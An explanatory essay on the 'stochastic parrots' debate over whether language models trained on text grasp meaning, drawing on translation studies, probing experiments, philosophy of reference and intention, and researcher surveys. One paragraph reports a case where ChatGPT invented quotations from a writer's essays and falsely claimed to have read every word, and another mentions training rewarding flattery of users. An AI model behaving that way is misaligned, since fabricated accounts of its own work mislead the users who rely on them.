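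This result is weaker than it may seem, because the limit applies to anyone who has only the words, including a person reading a single subtitle. It applied equally to the three models in the experiment that had also trained on pictures. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as context, which a chatbot usually has. The octopus lacks some context that A and B share, such as what is on the islands, so it will sometimes have to guess, as a friend on the telephone would. The experiment doesn't test contact with the world, because the researchers supplied the correct pronouns when they trained the small network. It shows how much information the words carry and that this is sometimes not enough.

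### Translation without translations

Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, such as English and French, without seeing any sentence paired with its translation. This can work because words in different languages stand in similar relations to each other. "Milk" relates to "cow" and "cheese" much as "lait" relates to "vache" and "fromage". Bender and Koller acknowledged that if such systems became as accurate as those that learn from human translations, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion. They would have to accept either that form can teach meaning or that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, the second of which they mentioned themselves.

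*A survey of neural-network-based methods utilising comparable data for finding translation equivalents* (2024) reports that systems without paired examples still lagged behind those with them, and that even a small dictionary improves them a lot. One reason is that words in different languages don't match one to one. For example, English "the" can be "der", "die" or "das" in German. Progress continues slowly. In *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026) combined several such systems and gained an average of 1.7 points for translation from English and 0.67 for translation into English, on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with a human translation.

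Large language models translate much better, but they aren't a clean test, because the web contains many translated pages. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) examined the training data of Google's PaLM and found enough accidental translation pairs to be useful for training a separate translation system.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested directly how much such pairs matter. They trained models from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish, and removed every document they could find that mixed two languages, about 2% of the total. They scored translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human translations. These are the averages:

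| Training text | Translation score |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 22.3 |
| No mixed-language documents | 9.8 |
| As above, plus documents that mix languages without translating | 12.4 |
| As above, but with translated documents instead | 20.2 |

Translated documents made up about 14% of the mixed-language ones, or roughly 0.3% of all the text, yet they accounted for most of the difference. Even to reach 9.8, the model had the help of five examples in each prompt. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) also found that translation ability depends strongly on such text. When a model received all its translated text at the start of training, it learned to translate and then lost the ability completely once the translated text ran out.

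The models trained without mixed-language documents still learned something that the languages share. Their translations usually kept the gist of a sentence but lost details. One German translation of "The students should receive a grant immediately" left out "immediately", and another turned "his kids" into "his family". When the models answered questions about a passage in another language, their scores fell by only about 10% on average.

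Two other results from 2024 are not fair tests of learning from unpaired text, although they look more encouraging. In *Effective Self-Mining of In-Context Examples for Unsupervised Machine Translation with LLMs* (2024), Llama 3 scored 41.75 with automatically produced examples in its prompt and 42.19 with human ones, but its original training text probably contained translations. The models in *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024) trained without paired documents and easily beat older systems that learned from unpaired text. But software had translated the newer models' training text from one language, so the different languages covered the same content.

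Even perfect translation would show only that two languages have matching structure. A system could translate the French word "lait" as "milk" every time without any contact with milk.

### Colors, directions and a board game

Researchers have also looked for structure inside models. The best-known early results are from 2021 and 2022, and Goldstein and Levinstein summarize them.

Abdou and colleagues (2021) examined how language models trained only on text represent color words. The relations between the words in the models' representations partly matched people's judgments of which colors look alike, so the models had learned something about how colors look.

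Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether GPT-3 could connect words to colors and directions after a few examples. They gave it the names of a few shades of red, each with the three numbers that computers use to specify the color, and it could then name shades of blue from their numbers. They also gave it small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labeled with the direction of the 1. After examples of only north and east, it could identify south and west. It still succeeded when they rotated the grids so that the correct answers no longer matched the words' ordinary meanings, which makes it unlikely that GPT-3 was repeating answers from its training text.

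GPT-3 therefore had a structure in which north is opposite south, and a few examples were enough to connect the whole structure to something new. But the connection came from the examples, as one would expect from the mirror-image world, and it linked the words only to other text, such as grids of zeros and the numbers for colors, not to actual landscapes or colors.

Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. The network learned to produce legal moves, and did so equally well in games that began with an opening move left out of the training data, so it hadn't just memorized games. The researchers then trained probes to predict from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were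 wrong only 1.7% of the time.

A probe can sometimes find information that a network doesn't use. To test whether this network used its representation of the board, the researchers altered its internal activity so that a square in the representation changed from, say, black to white. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, even for boards that can't occur in a real game. So the network was using the representation to choose its moves.

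Othello-GPT is strong evidence that prediction can produce more than a record of which symbols follow which. But it is evidence only of structure, because a wall of colored tiles that changed according to the same rules would fit the network's activity just as well as a board. The researchers knew which square was which only because they had trained the probes on real boards. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the rules of Othello are a bit like a grammar, so learning them may be weak evidence that a model can learn how physical things behave. They also cite Vafa and colleagues (2024), who found that models can do well on tests of this kind even when their internal models are not very coherent.

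### Languages that nobody has spoken

In the more recent *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested models with invented languages. They wanted tasks that a model would be very unlikely to get right if it relied only on familiar patterns of words and letters. They described the rules of each language in English and gave no examples. Searches of eight large collections of training text found nothing resembling the tasks. Each model attempted each task 50 times.

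One task used a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. In one version the researchers just asked for a story. In another they included the list but asked for an ordinary English story, and in a third they described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models just repeated what was in the prompt, both versions with the list would have produced similar text. These are the median shares of rare letter pairs in the output:

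| Model | No list | List, but ordinary English | Story in the new language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, without reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The figure of 7.6% is low because it includes the English reasoning that Qwen generated before the story. Without the reasoning, it was 62.9%.

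A harder task was translating between two invented languages under about 15 rules. In one language, for instance, the ending "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the other, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so a model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. All five models came closer to the correct answers than random strings did, and Qwen with reasoning sometimes got an answer exactly right. In another version, which used mostly numbers and punctuation marks, Qwen with reasoning did far better than the other models, while OLMo and Llama showed no clear sign of following the rules.

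These results are hard to explain by familiar word patterns, because following those patterns would usually have led to the wrong output. Zimmerman and colleagues define the "strong" parrot hypothesis as the view that such patterns explain everything models do. But Bender and her co-authors claim that models produce text without any reference to meaning, and they could hold that view without accepting the strong hypothesis. Llama gave the weakest evidence, and it was the only model in the experiment that had been trained to do little besides predict text, which makes it the closest to Bender and Koller's definition. Later training on instructions may explain some of the other models' success.

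The study also looked only at the models' outputs, not at what happened inside them. It shows that a model can keep track of relations such as past and future while the symbols for them change, which is fairly abstract structure. But the models received and produced only text, so the study doesn't show that they connected text to anything else. The octopus in the thought experiment could in principle do as well without knowing what a coconut is.

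### Four objections to the parrot view

Goldstein and Levinstein make four objections to the parrot view, which they interpret as the claim that language models don't represent the world because their training only teaches them to predict words.

Critics object that human thinking also involves a good deal of pattern learning, and nobody concludes from this that people don't understand anything. This objection works against anyone who thinks that pattern learning rules out understanding. But Bender and Koller's complaint is that these systems learn patterns only in text, while people also learn patterns in what they see and do.

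A better objection is that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. A model that has to predict the next word of a physics textbook would benefit from some representation of physics. This explains why such a representation could develop in a system that nobody trained to have one, as it did in Othello-GPT.

Goldstein and Levinstein also point to abilities that developers didn't train for, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. These abilities are evidence against the view that models only repeat their training text, but most of the tasks start and end with text, so they don't show that a model has contact with anything beyond text. Goldstein and Levinstein also mistakenly cite Chen and colleagues (2021) as an example of coding ability without specific training in programming. The main model in that work had received extra training on a large amount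 of public code.

The remaining objection rests on the internal representations described above. They count most strongly against the 2021 description of a system "haphazardly stitching together" bits of language. Whether they also answer Bender and Koller's argument depends on whether structure is enough for meaning.

Goldstein and Levinstein offer two ways a system that has seen only text might have contact with the things the text is about. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing affects the model's internal activity, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. A capable octopus could also form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, much as scientists formed hypotheses about atoms before anyone could see one. How indirect a connection can be and still count depends on one's theory of reference. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on whether the octopus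 represents the catapult.

They also note that their argument is about a model's internal states, not the text it generates. Someone with beliefs and desires can read French sentences aloud from a phonetic script without knowing any French. Whether the sentences meant anything when that person spoke them would be a separate question.

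## Does text need an author with intentions in order to mean something?

If someone reads French sentences aloud without understanding them, whether the sentences mean anything depends on whether meaning requires an intention. The 2020 and 2021 papers both rely on a close tie between meaning and intention, which many philosophers and AI researchers dispute.

### Marks in the sand

The best-known theory of this kind comes from Paul Grice's 1957 article "Meaning". Smoke means fire whether or not anybody wants it to, and Grice called this natural meaning. On Grice's account, a speaker, by contrast, means something by an utterance if they intend it to affect an audience, and intend the effect to happen because the audience recognizes that intention. Someone who wants a housemate to think it is raining could secretly leave a wet umbrella in the hall. The housemate may form the belief, but nobody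 has told them anything. If the person says "It's raining" instead, the housemate forms the belief because they recognize that the speaker wants them to. Grice hoped to explain the standing meaning of words in terms of what speakers mean by them.

Suppose that waves wash over a beach and leave marks that read "Meet me at the bank." The marks have natural meaning, since they show how far the tide came in. But nobody is asking for a meeting, and there is no answer to whether "bank" means a place that keeps money or the side of a river. If a person had scratched the same marks with a stick, "bank" would mean whichever one that person had in mind. On an intention-based view, the waves left no message for a passer-by to misunderstand, even if he goes and waits outside the nearest bank.

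Bender and her co-authors treat generated text much like these marks, but they don't develop a theory of meaning to justify this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) develop one in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions.

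In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so her listeners will think she is talking about that, which would make her statement true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. They also argue that something about the speaker has to settle which language they are using, since "boot" can refer to part of a car in Britain but not in Canada, and any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. For Sita to intend the animal, it is enough that her concept of it led her to say "bat", even if she had no conscious thought about what she meant.

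Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing that could settle which meaning an ambiguous word has. It receives numbers that stand for tokens, and it has no way to determine whether they encode language or, say, proteins. So if a chatbot generates the sentence "a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", there is no fact about which kind of bat the word refers to. Readers give the sentence what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that this pretense is often useful, because it can lead readers to true beliefs.

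Hattiangadi and Schoubye are mistaken in one of their supporting claims, that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the first step. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that current models compute a new list for each occurrence of a word from the text around it. For example, training pushes the lists for "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" in one direction and those near "din" and "banging" in another, because this improves the model's predictions. A model that generates a sentence about flying mammals is therefore likely to have an internal state for "bat" that is associated with animals. This resembles the test that Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply to Sita, which is based on what led her to say the word. They could reply that the model's state isn't a concept of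 an animal. But then their argument would no longer depend on the ambiguity of "bat", and the dispute would again be about what a system can learn from text.

### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić present the problem as three claims that can't all be true: chatbots' text is meaningful, meaningful text requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Bender and her co-authors deny that the text is meaningful. Stone and Stojnić instead reject the requirement for communicative intentions, relying mainly on evidence about people.

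Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. The answer is false, and the contestant loses the point, because "rats" still meant rats even though the contestant never intended to use the word. Or suppose a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." A nurse who then tests a patient has misunderstood what the doctor meant but can fairly claim to have followed the instructions as written.

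According to Stone and Stojnić, "rats" is a word because of the process that produced it. The contestant's mind selected it from a stored vocabulary, and the contestant had learned it from other speakers, who had learned it from others. A language model also selects among items it acquired from people's use of them, but a wave doesn't select anything. Stone and Stojnić can therefore accept that generated text is meaningful without saying the same of the marks on the beach.

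A follower of Grice could object that the contestant and the doctor both intended to say something. But the contestant's intention was about cats, which does not seem to explain why "rats" meant rats. The follower could add that "rats" has a standing meaning only because people normally use it intentionally. That is plausible, but it requires intentions only somewhere in the history of the language, and the words in generated text have that history too. To show that generated text has no standing meaning, one would have to argue that every use of a word needs a suitable intention, and slips of the tongue are good evidence against this.

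Critics of chatbots have their own reason to accept that the text is meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Its replies included quotations of lines she hadn't written and an assurance that it was reading "every word". Stone and Stojnić argue that critics can call such replies false only if the replies make claims. Bender could instead give the clumsier but not obviously wrong answer that readers are likely to take the replies as claims, and that those claims would be false.

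Stone and Stojnić leave aside whether a chatbot itself means anything by what it generates. Their view therefore contradicts the broad claim that generated text is meaningless, but not the 2021 paper's narrower claim that readers are mistaken when they find a communicative intent behind the text.

### Words with a history

The idea that words carry their history with them comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1970s that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head. In Kripke's simplified picture, someone names a thing, other people pick up the name, and later uses refer to the thing first named. Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet their word "elm" still refers to elms, partly because they defer to people who know about trees.

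Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is some other compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to language models. They imagine that Luke, who has just read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved this. Everything of substance that Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead, but Luke has still said something false about Peano. If ants traced the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano"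 goes back to Peano.

In Mandelkern and Linzen's view, the argument that a system can't get reference from form alone leaves out the history of how people have used words. A model's training text consists of forms that people have already used to refer to things, and that may be enough for the model's words to refer to them too. The same would apply to the octopus on the telegraph cable, whose word "coconut" came from people who used it for coconuts. But Mandelkern and Linzen also note that Bender and Koller were asking a different question, which was whether a system could learn what words refer to. The octopus could send a message about coconuts without knowing what a coconut is.

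Kripke himself thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as the earlier speaker did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, because small children use names successfully before they can explain anything about reference. They leave open whether a model could have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that it couldn't, because even an unconscious intention of this kind requires a concept of the thing named.

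It is also unclear what it takes to belong to a speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen regard a chatbot's ordinary conversation as some evidence that it belongs. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that children, unlike language models, acquire language by interacting with other people and with a world they share, which suggests that chatbots don't belong. But Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and has learned to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to accept that his words refer to things outside. They are probably right, but people may be responding as much to Izzy being a human who wants to get out as to his use of words.

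In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose a theory of reference that does not require an intention. On this theory, a system can refer to whatever was the main cause of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this fails for shared names. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and if most of the training text with that name is about a famous boxer, then a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to a theory based only on the training text, but a theory could also take the current conversation into account.

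Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further. They argue that ChatGPT understands questions, makes assertions, and has beliefs and desires. They therefore reject one of Stone and Stojnić's three claims, that chatbots have no communicative intentions. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and infer what mental states this requires. One section is titled "Why You Should Ignore the Octopus and Searle's Chinese Room". According to Stone and Stojnić, the book emphasizes that design, training data and error signals can all tie a model's states to things in the world. The octopus story leaves out at least design, since nobody designed the octopus to talk about anything.

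Cappelen and Dever also object to arguments that a model is "just" a text predictor. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it is still worth a hundred dollars. They are right that a description of how something works doesn't by itself rule out other descriptions. But their starting point is open to doubt, because people's impressions of a conversation can be wrong, as when some people took ELIZA for a human. Stone and Stojnić add that the book doesn't explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could consist of.

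### Meaning as a place in a network

Kripke and Putnam were concerned with how words connect to things. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that meaning often doesn't need such a connection. "Justice" is meaningful although there is no object to point to, and so is "aphid-sized accordion", although presumably nobody has made one. Even the meaning of a concrete term such as "postage stamp" doesn't seem to be settled by the things it refers to. A country could have stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages. People who have never considered such stamps would still recognize them as stamps, because they know how stamps relate to paying, letters and delivery. Philosophers call these relations a concept's conceptual role.

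According to Piantadosi and Hill, the octopus story assumes that reference is the key to meaning without showing that it is. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, so the octopus would lack some of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but have other parts. They compare the octopus to people who didn't know that water is H₂O. Those people couldn't identify water by its composition, but the word still meant something to them, and chemistry later added to its meaning.

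If this is right, one can tell what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training data, as Bender and Koller try to do. The work on color words and Othello examines these relations and gives Piantadosi and Hill limited support. They also argue that a model could plausibly learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text, much as people can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity shaped them.

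Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even a word as simple as "and", which doesn't refer to an object, has its meaning only when it joins claims that already have one. "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true. An electrical circuit can have the same structure, with a light that comes on only if two switches are on, but the circuit doesn't mean "and". Piantadosi and Hill could answer that a language model has vastly more relations than the circuit's one, which leaves far fewer possible interpretations. But the example of the mirror-image world showed that some differences in meaning remain however many relations a system has.

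Their treatment of communicative intent is weaker. They say that a model's text has one kind of intent because it comes from internal states that have meaning. By this standard, any device that displays a meaningful internal state would have intentions, which is much less than Grice had in mind. They also think models probably do some implicit planning as they generate text. That would be closer to an intention, but they infer it from how models work rather than from experimental evidence.

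Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, think that much of the dispute comes from treating language, meaning and understanding as single things. Suppose a person carrying a heavy load walks up to a closed door and calls out "Door!" One listener might know how to use the word in sentences, another might be able to point to the door, and a third might realize that the person needs help. Someone who replies "Yes, it is" understands the word but not the request. Sahlgren and Carlsson accept that a model trained only on text has just the first of these abilities, but they see no reason to deny that it is real understanding. They also suggest that the octopus might well have something useful to say about bears if it had more text to learn from, such as twenty years of traffic on a transatlantic internet cable.

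"The Singleton Fallacy" argues that defining understanding through intents has an odd result. A scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables has a goal and can sort a caller's replies into a few types of intent, so it would understand language more fully than a model that does nearly as well as people on reading tests. Bender and Koller could reasonably reply that a label in a script is not an intent. They also distinguish standing meaning from communicative intent, so they don't treat meaning as a single thing, even though they reserve the word "meaning" for one part of it. The criticism works better against people who say that models "don't understand" without saying which kind of understanding they mean.

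### Libraries and new names

A printed copy of a biography means what its author's manuscript meant, although a printing press has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether generated text could get its meaning from human writing in a similar way. They use the term "bibliotechnism" for the view that a language model is a tool for passing on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier.

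The meaning of new sentences is harder to explain than the meaning of copies. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that picks single words at random from existing texts. Each word keeps its borrowed meaning, but any sentence the words formed would be an accident, like sand dunes in the shape of writing. Another program takes a real sentence and replaces the name in it, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but they argue that it is meaningful because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original. They think a language model similarly passes on the intelligibility of its training text. A model trained on sensible text generates sensible text, and one trained on gibberish would very probably generate gibberish.

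Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with their own thought experiment. Suppose people had written the same sentences but meant different things by them. A model trained on their text would be exactly the same, so it can't be responding to the meaning. This is true, but Putnam would expect it. People on Earth and Twin Earth could also have had the same thoughts about "water", and the word would still have referred to different liquids because it had a different history on each planet.

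Borrowed meaning can't easily explain how a name coined by a model refers to someone. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, give them a made-up name and state true facts about them. It generated a text about "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet in support of the third estate, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have borrowed its reference from earlier uses.

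Lederman and Mahowald argue against the idea that the reference comes from the intentions of other people, such as the model's creators or the user who wrote the prompt. The name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if the creators had built the same model for another purpose, or if a random process had produced the prompt. They also doubt that human ratings in training can explain the reference, because they expect that models without such training could do the task too. They find an appeal to the reader more promising. But a reader could make just as much sense of a sentence that the wind had written in the sand, so this approach would need some other way to distinguish the model's text from the wind's.

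The simplest explanation may be that GPT-4 intended the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives this theory some credence should treat such cases as some evidence that models have intentions, though they don't commit to the theory themselves.

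Stone and Stojnić think that no intention is needed. If a friend with a poor memory for French history wrote the same text with the politician Paul Barras in mind, it would still be about Robespierre, because he is the person it fits. The fit isn't perfect, though, because the most famous pamphlet for the third estate was by Emmanuel Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. GPT-4 may also not have settled on anyone when it generated the name. One could test this by having it continue from the first sentence many times and checking whether the text always described the same person. Lederman and Mahowald present the text as an illustration and say that establishing how reliably models do this would take much more work.

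### Representing an intention and having one

If a model had an intention, it would presumably be an internal state that shapes the text. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models can have something close to this. Working out what an author believes and wants helps to predict how a text continues, so a model may come to represent these things. The representation then influences what the model generates, much as an author's intention would.

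Andreas demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where the two sets contradicted each other. A small network learned to predict the articles without any information about who wrote them. Partway through an article, a probe could identify the type of author from the network's internal activity 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that type's beliefs.

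An earlier experiment by Radford and colleagues (2017) found something similar with real text. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and it could classify film reviews with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network generated positive or negative reviews to match.

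These results are evidence against the claim that a model trained on text can't learn anything about the intentions of the people who wrote it. But representing an intention is different from having it. A biographer can describe Napoleon's plan to invade Russia without planning to invade Russia. Andreas accepts the distinction and says that the toy network as a whole is "clearly not" an agent with communicative intent, because its beliefs aren't consistent from one article to the next.

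The comparison with the biographer is imperfect because the network's representation of an author controls the text, while the biographer's knowledge of the plan has no effect on the armies. The network is more like an actor, whose performance depends on what the character wants. But an actor also has their own intentions, such as to entertain the audience, and Bender and her co-authors would say that a language model has nothing comparable. Developers now train models to respond as one fairly consistent assistant, so the reason Andreas gives about the toy network applies less well to them. Stone and Stojnić still doubt that such a model has intentions, because its training rewards particular texts in particular conversations, and a text can score well for reasons other than what it conveys, such as flattering the user. An interpretationist would be less troubled by this if attributing intentions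 to the model predicts its behavior well.

The table compares the views on three kinds of generated text: a sentence copied from the training data, a new sentence that seems true, and a new name such as "Marion Starlight". Where a view's holders don't discuss a case, the entry gives what the view implies.

| View | Copied sentence | New sentence that seems true | New name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
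| Each use needs an intention (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Keeps the author's meaning if the process preserves it, as a photocopier does | Has only the meaning that readers pretend it has, so it isn't strictly true | Refers to nothing |
| Conventions are enough (Stone and Stojnić) | Has its ordinary meaning | Has its ordinary meaning and is true | Refers to whoever the text fits |
| Words refer through a community (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Its words refer if the model belongs to the community | Its words refer if the model belongs to the community | Has no history yet, so something else has to give it a reference |
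| Chatbots are full speakers (Cappelen and Dever) | The chatbot can mean it | The chatbot can mean it | The chatbot can mean someone by it |
| Meaning is a role in a network (Piantadosi and Hill) | Has meaning for the model if its internal concepts relate in the right way | Has meaning for the model if its internal concepts relate in the right way | Gains meaning from its links to other concepts, with or without a reference |
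| Meaning is borrowed (Lederman and Mahowald) | Borrows its meaning from the original | Borrows its meaning if the model reliably passes on intelligibility | Seems to refer, but borrowing doesn't easily explain how |
| Models represent intentions (Andreas; not a theory of meaning) | The model may represent what the author intended | The model may represent what a likely author would intend | The model may represent an author who uses the name for someone |

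## How have researchers received the argument?

The comparison with parrots is older than the 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. The philosopher Regina Rini had used the phrase "statistical parrot", and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had used "randomized parrots". "Stochastic parrots" became famous partly because of a dispute at Google, where Gebru and Mitchell led a team on AI ethics. Gebru left in December 2020 after managers objected to a draft of the paper. Gebru says that Google fired her, while the company described her departure as a resignation. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, and the paper lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

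The paper was in the news before it was presented at a conference in March 2021. Bender's web page of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, lists seven articles from before the conference. Four of their headlines mention Google, and none mentions meaning.

### The first responses

In a hostile early reply, *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the philosopher of science Michael Lissack called the draft of the "stochastic parrots" paper advocacy presented as research. He wrote that it listed harms without weighing them against benefits and relied on twelve unstated presuppositions, such as that a method nobody can explain is always worse than one people can explain.

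None of the twelve is about meaning. In early 2021 Lissack, one of the paper's harshest critics, largely agreed with it on that subject and accepted something close to its most famous claim. He thought it dangerous to pass off GPT-3's paragraphs as "coherent thought", because a network's statistical output isn't the product of coherent reasoning, even when it looks that way. He treated this as fairly obvious.

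In August 2021, researchers at Stanford University took a less certain view in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report on large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Its section on understanding describes three views of what understanding language could mean: having the right internal representations, knowing what would make sentences true, or just being disposed to use language in the right way. The section tentatively concludes that skepticism about whether future models could understand language may be premature, especially for models that train on more than text. Christopher Potts, a linguist who helped write the section, had argued in a 2020 essay that there were no compelling reasons to think language models couldn't achieve understanding.

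The Stanford report's conclusion is closer to Bender and Koller's than it may seem, because they had agreed that captioned photographs could supply some of what text leaves out. The two sides disagree about models trained only on text, where the report suggests keeping an open mind and Bender and Koller think the matter is settled.

The critic segyges later wrote in *Polly wants a better argument* that the argument was already obsolete when it came out. Researchers had been training systems on pictures with descriptions since 2015, and OpenAI announced CLIP, which learns from both images and text, two months before the conference. These systems don't refute Bender and Koller, but they show that the argument never covered the whole field, even in 2021, so people were likely to apply the phrase "stochastic parrots" to systems it didn't fit.

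### What surveys show

The best evidence of what researchers in natural language processing (NLP) thought comes from a survey in May and June 2022, about half a year before the release of ChatGPT. Julian Michael, who wrote the essay on the octopus, ran it with ten colleagues, and they reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). They wanted active researchers, so they counted only people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They got responses from 327 eligible researchers, about 5% of the total.

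The survey asked respondents whether they agreed that, with enough data and computing power, some text-generating model that had learned only from text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Among those who took a side, 51% agreed. On average, respondents had predicted that 49% would agree, so they judged the division accurately.

This statement is close to a direct denial of Bender and Koller's argument, so about half the respondents seem to have rejected the argument. However, the survey deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to use the word as they thought the field should. Two people who agreed about everything a model can do could still have given opposite answers if only one of them thought understanding requires a connection to the world.

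In response to a related statement, 67% of respondents agreed that a model could understand language if it was trained on images and other data as well as text. At least 16% or so must therefore have thought that a model could understand language but not from text alone, which is roughly Bender and Koller's position. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests can measure understanding, so some people apparently thought that a model could learn to understand from text but that text-only tests couldn't show it. The octopus story has the same difficulty if one treats it as a test.

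The even split is only approximate. In the United States, 61% agreed with the first statement, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans were overrepresented, making up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. If Americans had made up 35% of the sample, and Americans and non-Americans had each answered as they did, overall agreement would have been about 46%. Men were also much more likely to agree (58%) than women (37%).

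The closest newer survey is *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), which collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in several fields, including linguistics and neuroscience. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent. This doesn't mean that opinion had turned against the models since 2022, because the earlier survey asked instead whether some model could ever understand language.

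The answers about embodiment, which means being situated in a physical environment, bear on grounding. Of the respondents, 53% said that current systems lack embodiment, but only 23% considered it relevant to intelligence. So at least 30% thought that it was missing and didn't consider it relevant to intelligence, though they might have answered differently about meaning.

Researchers' positions also vary more than a yes-or-no question can show. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) sorts them by whether they attribute meaning to language models, to chatbots trained on feedback, or to both; by whether this meaning consists of inferences or of reference to things; and by whether any reference comes from causes inside or outside the model. These distinctions allow for sixteen possible positions. Søgaard found people arguing for only five of them, and prefers a sixth.

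### How the phrase became a label

The parrots paper had over 8,000 citations by the time Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) published an October 2024 interview with Bender in *Unsafe AI for Education*. The American Dialect Society had chosen "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT", and companies and products were named after the phrase.

Bender said in the interview that the authors had felt "on thin ice" with this part of the paper, because in late 2020 most people weren't using language models to generate text. In speech recognition, for example, other software suggests several possible transcripts of a recording, and a language model ranks them by how closely they resemble its training text. The words still come from the person who spoke, so somebody meant them. The argument about meaning applied only when a model generated text by itself.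 Most people now associate language models with that use, which helps to explain why this page became the best-known part of the paper.

As the phrase spread, people began to use it for one side in a general debate about AI. At the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* event, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of the 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", on whether chatbots really understand. The phrase also became an insult, first for language models and then for people. Bender dislikes this use. She thinks the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, since real parrots surely have inner lives.

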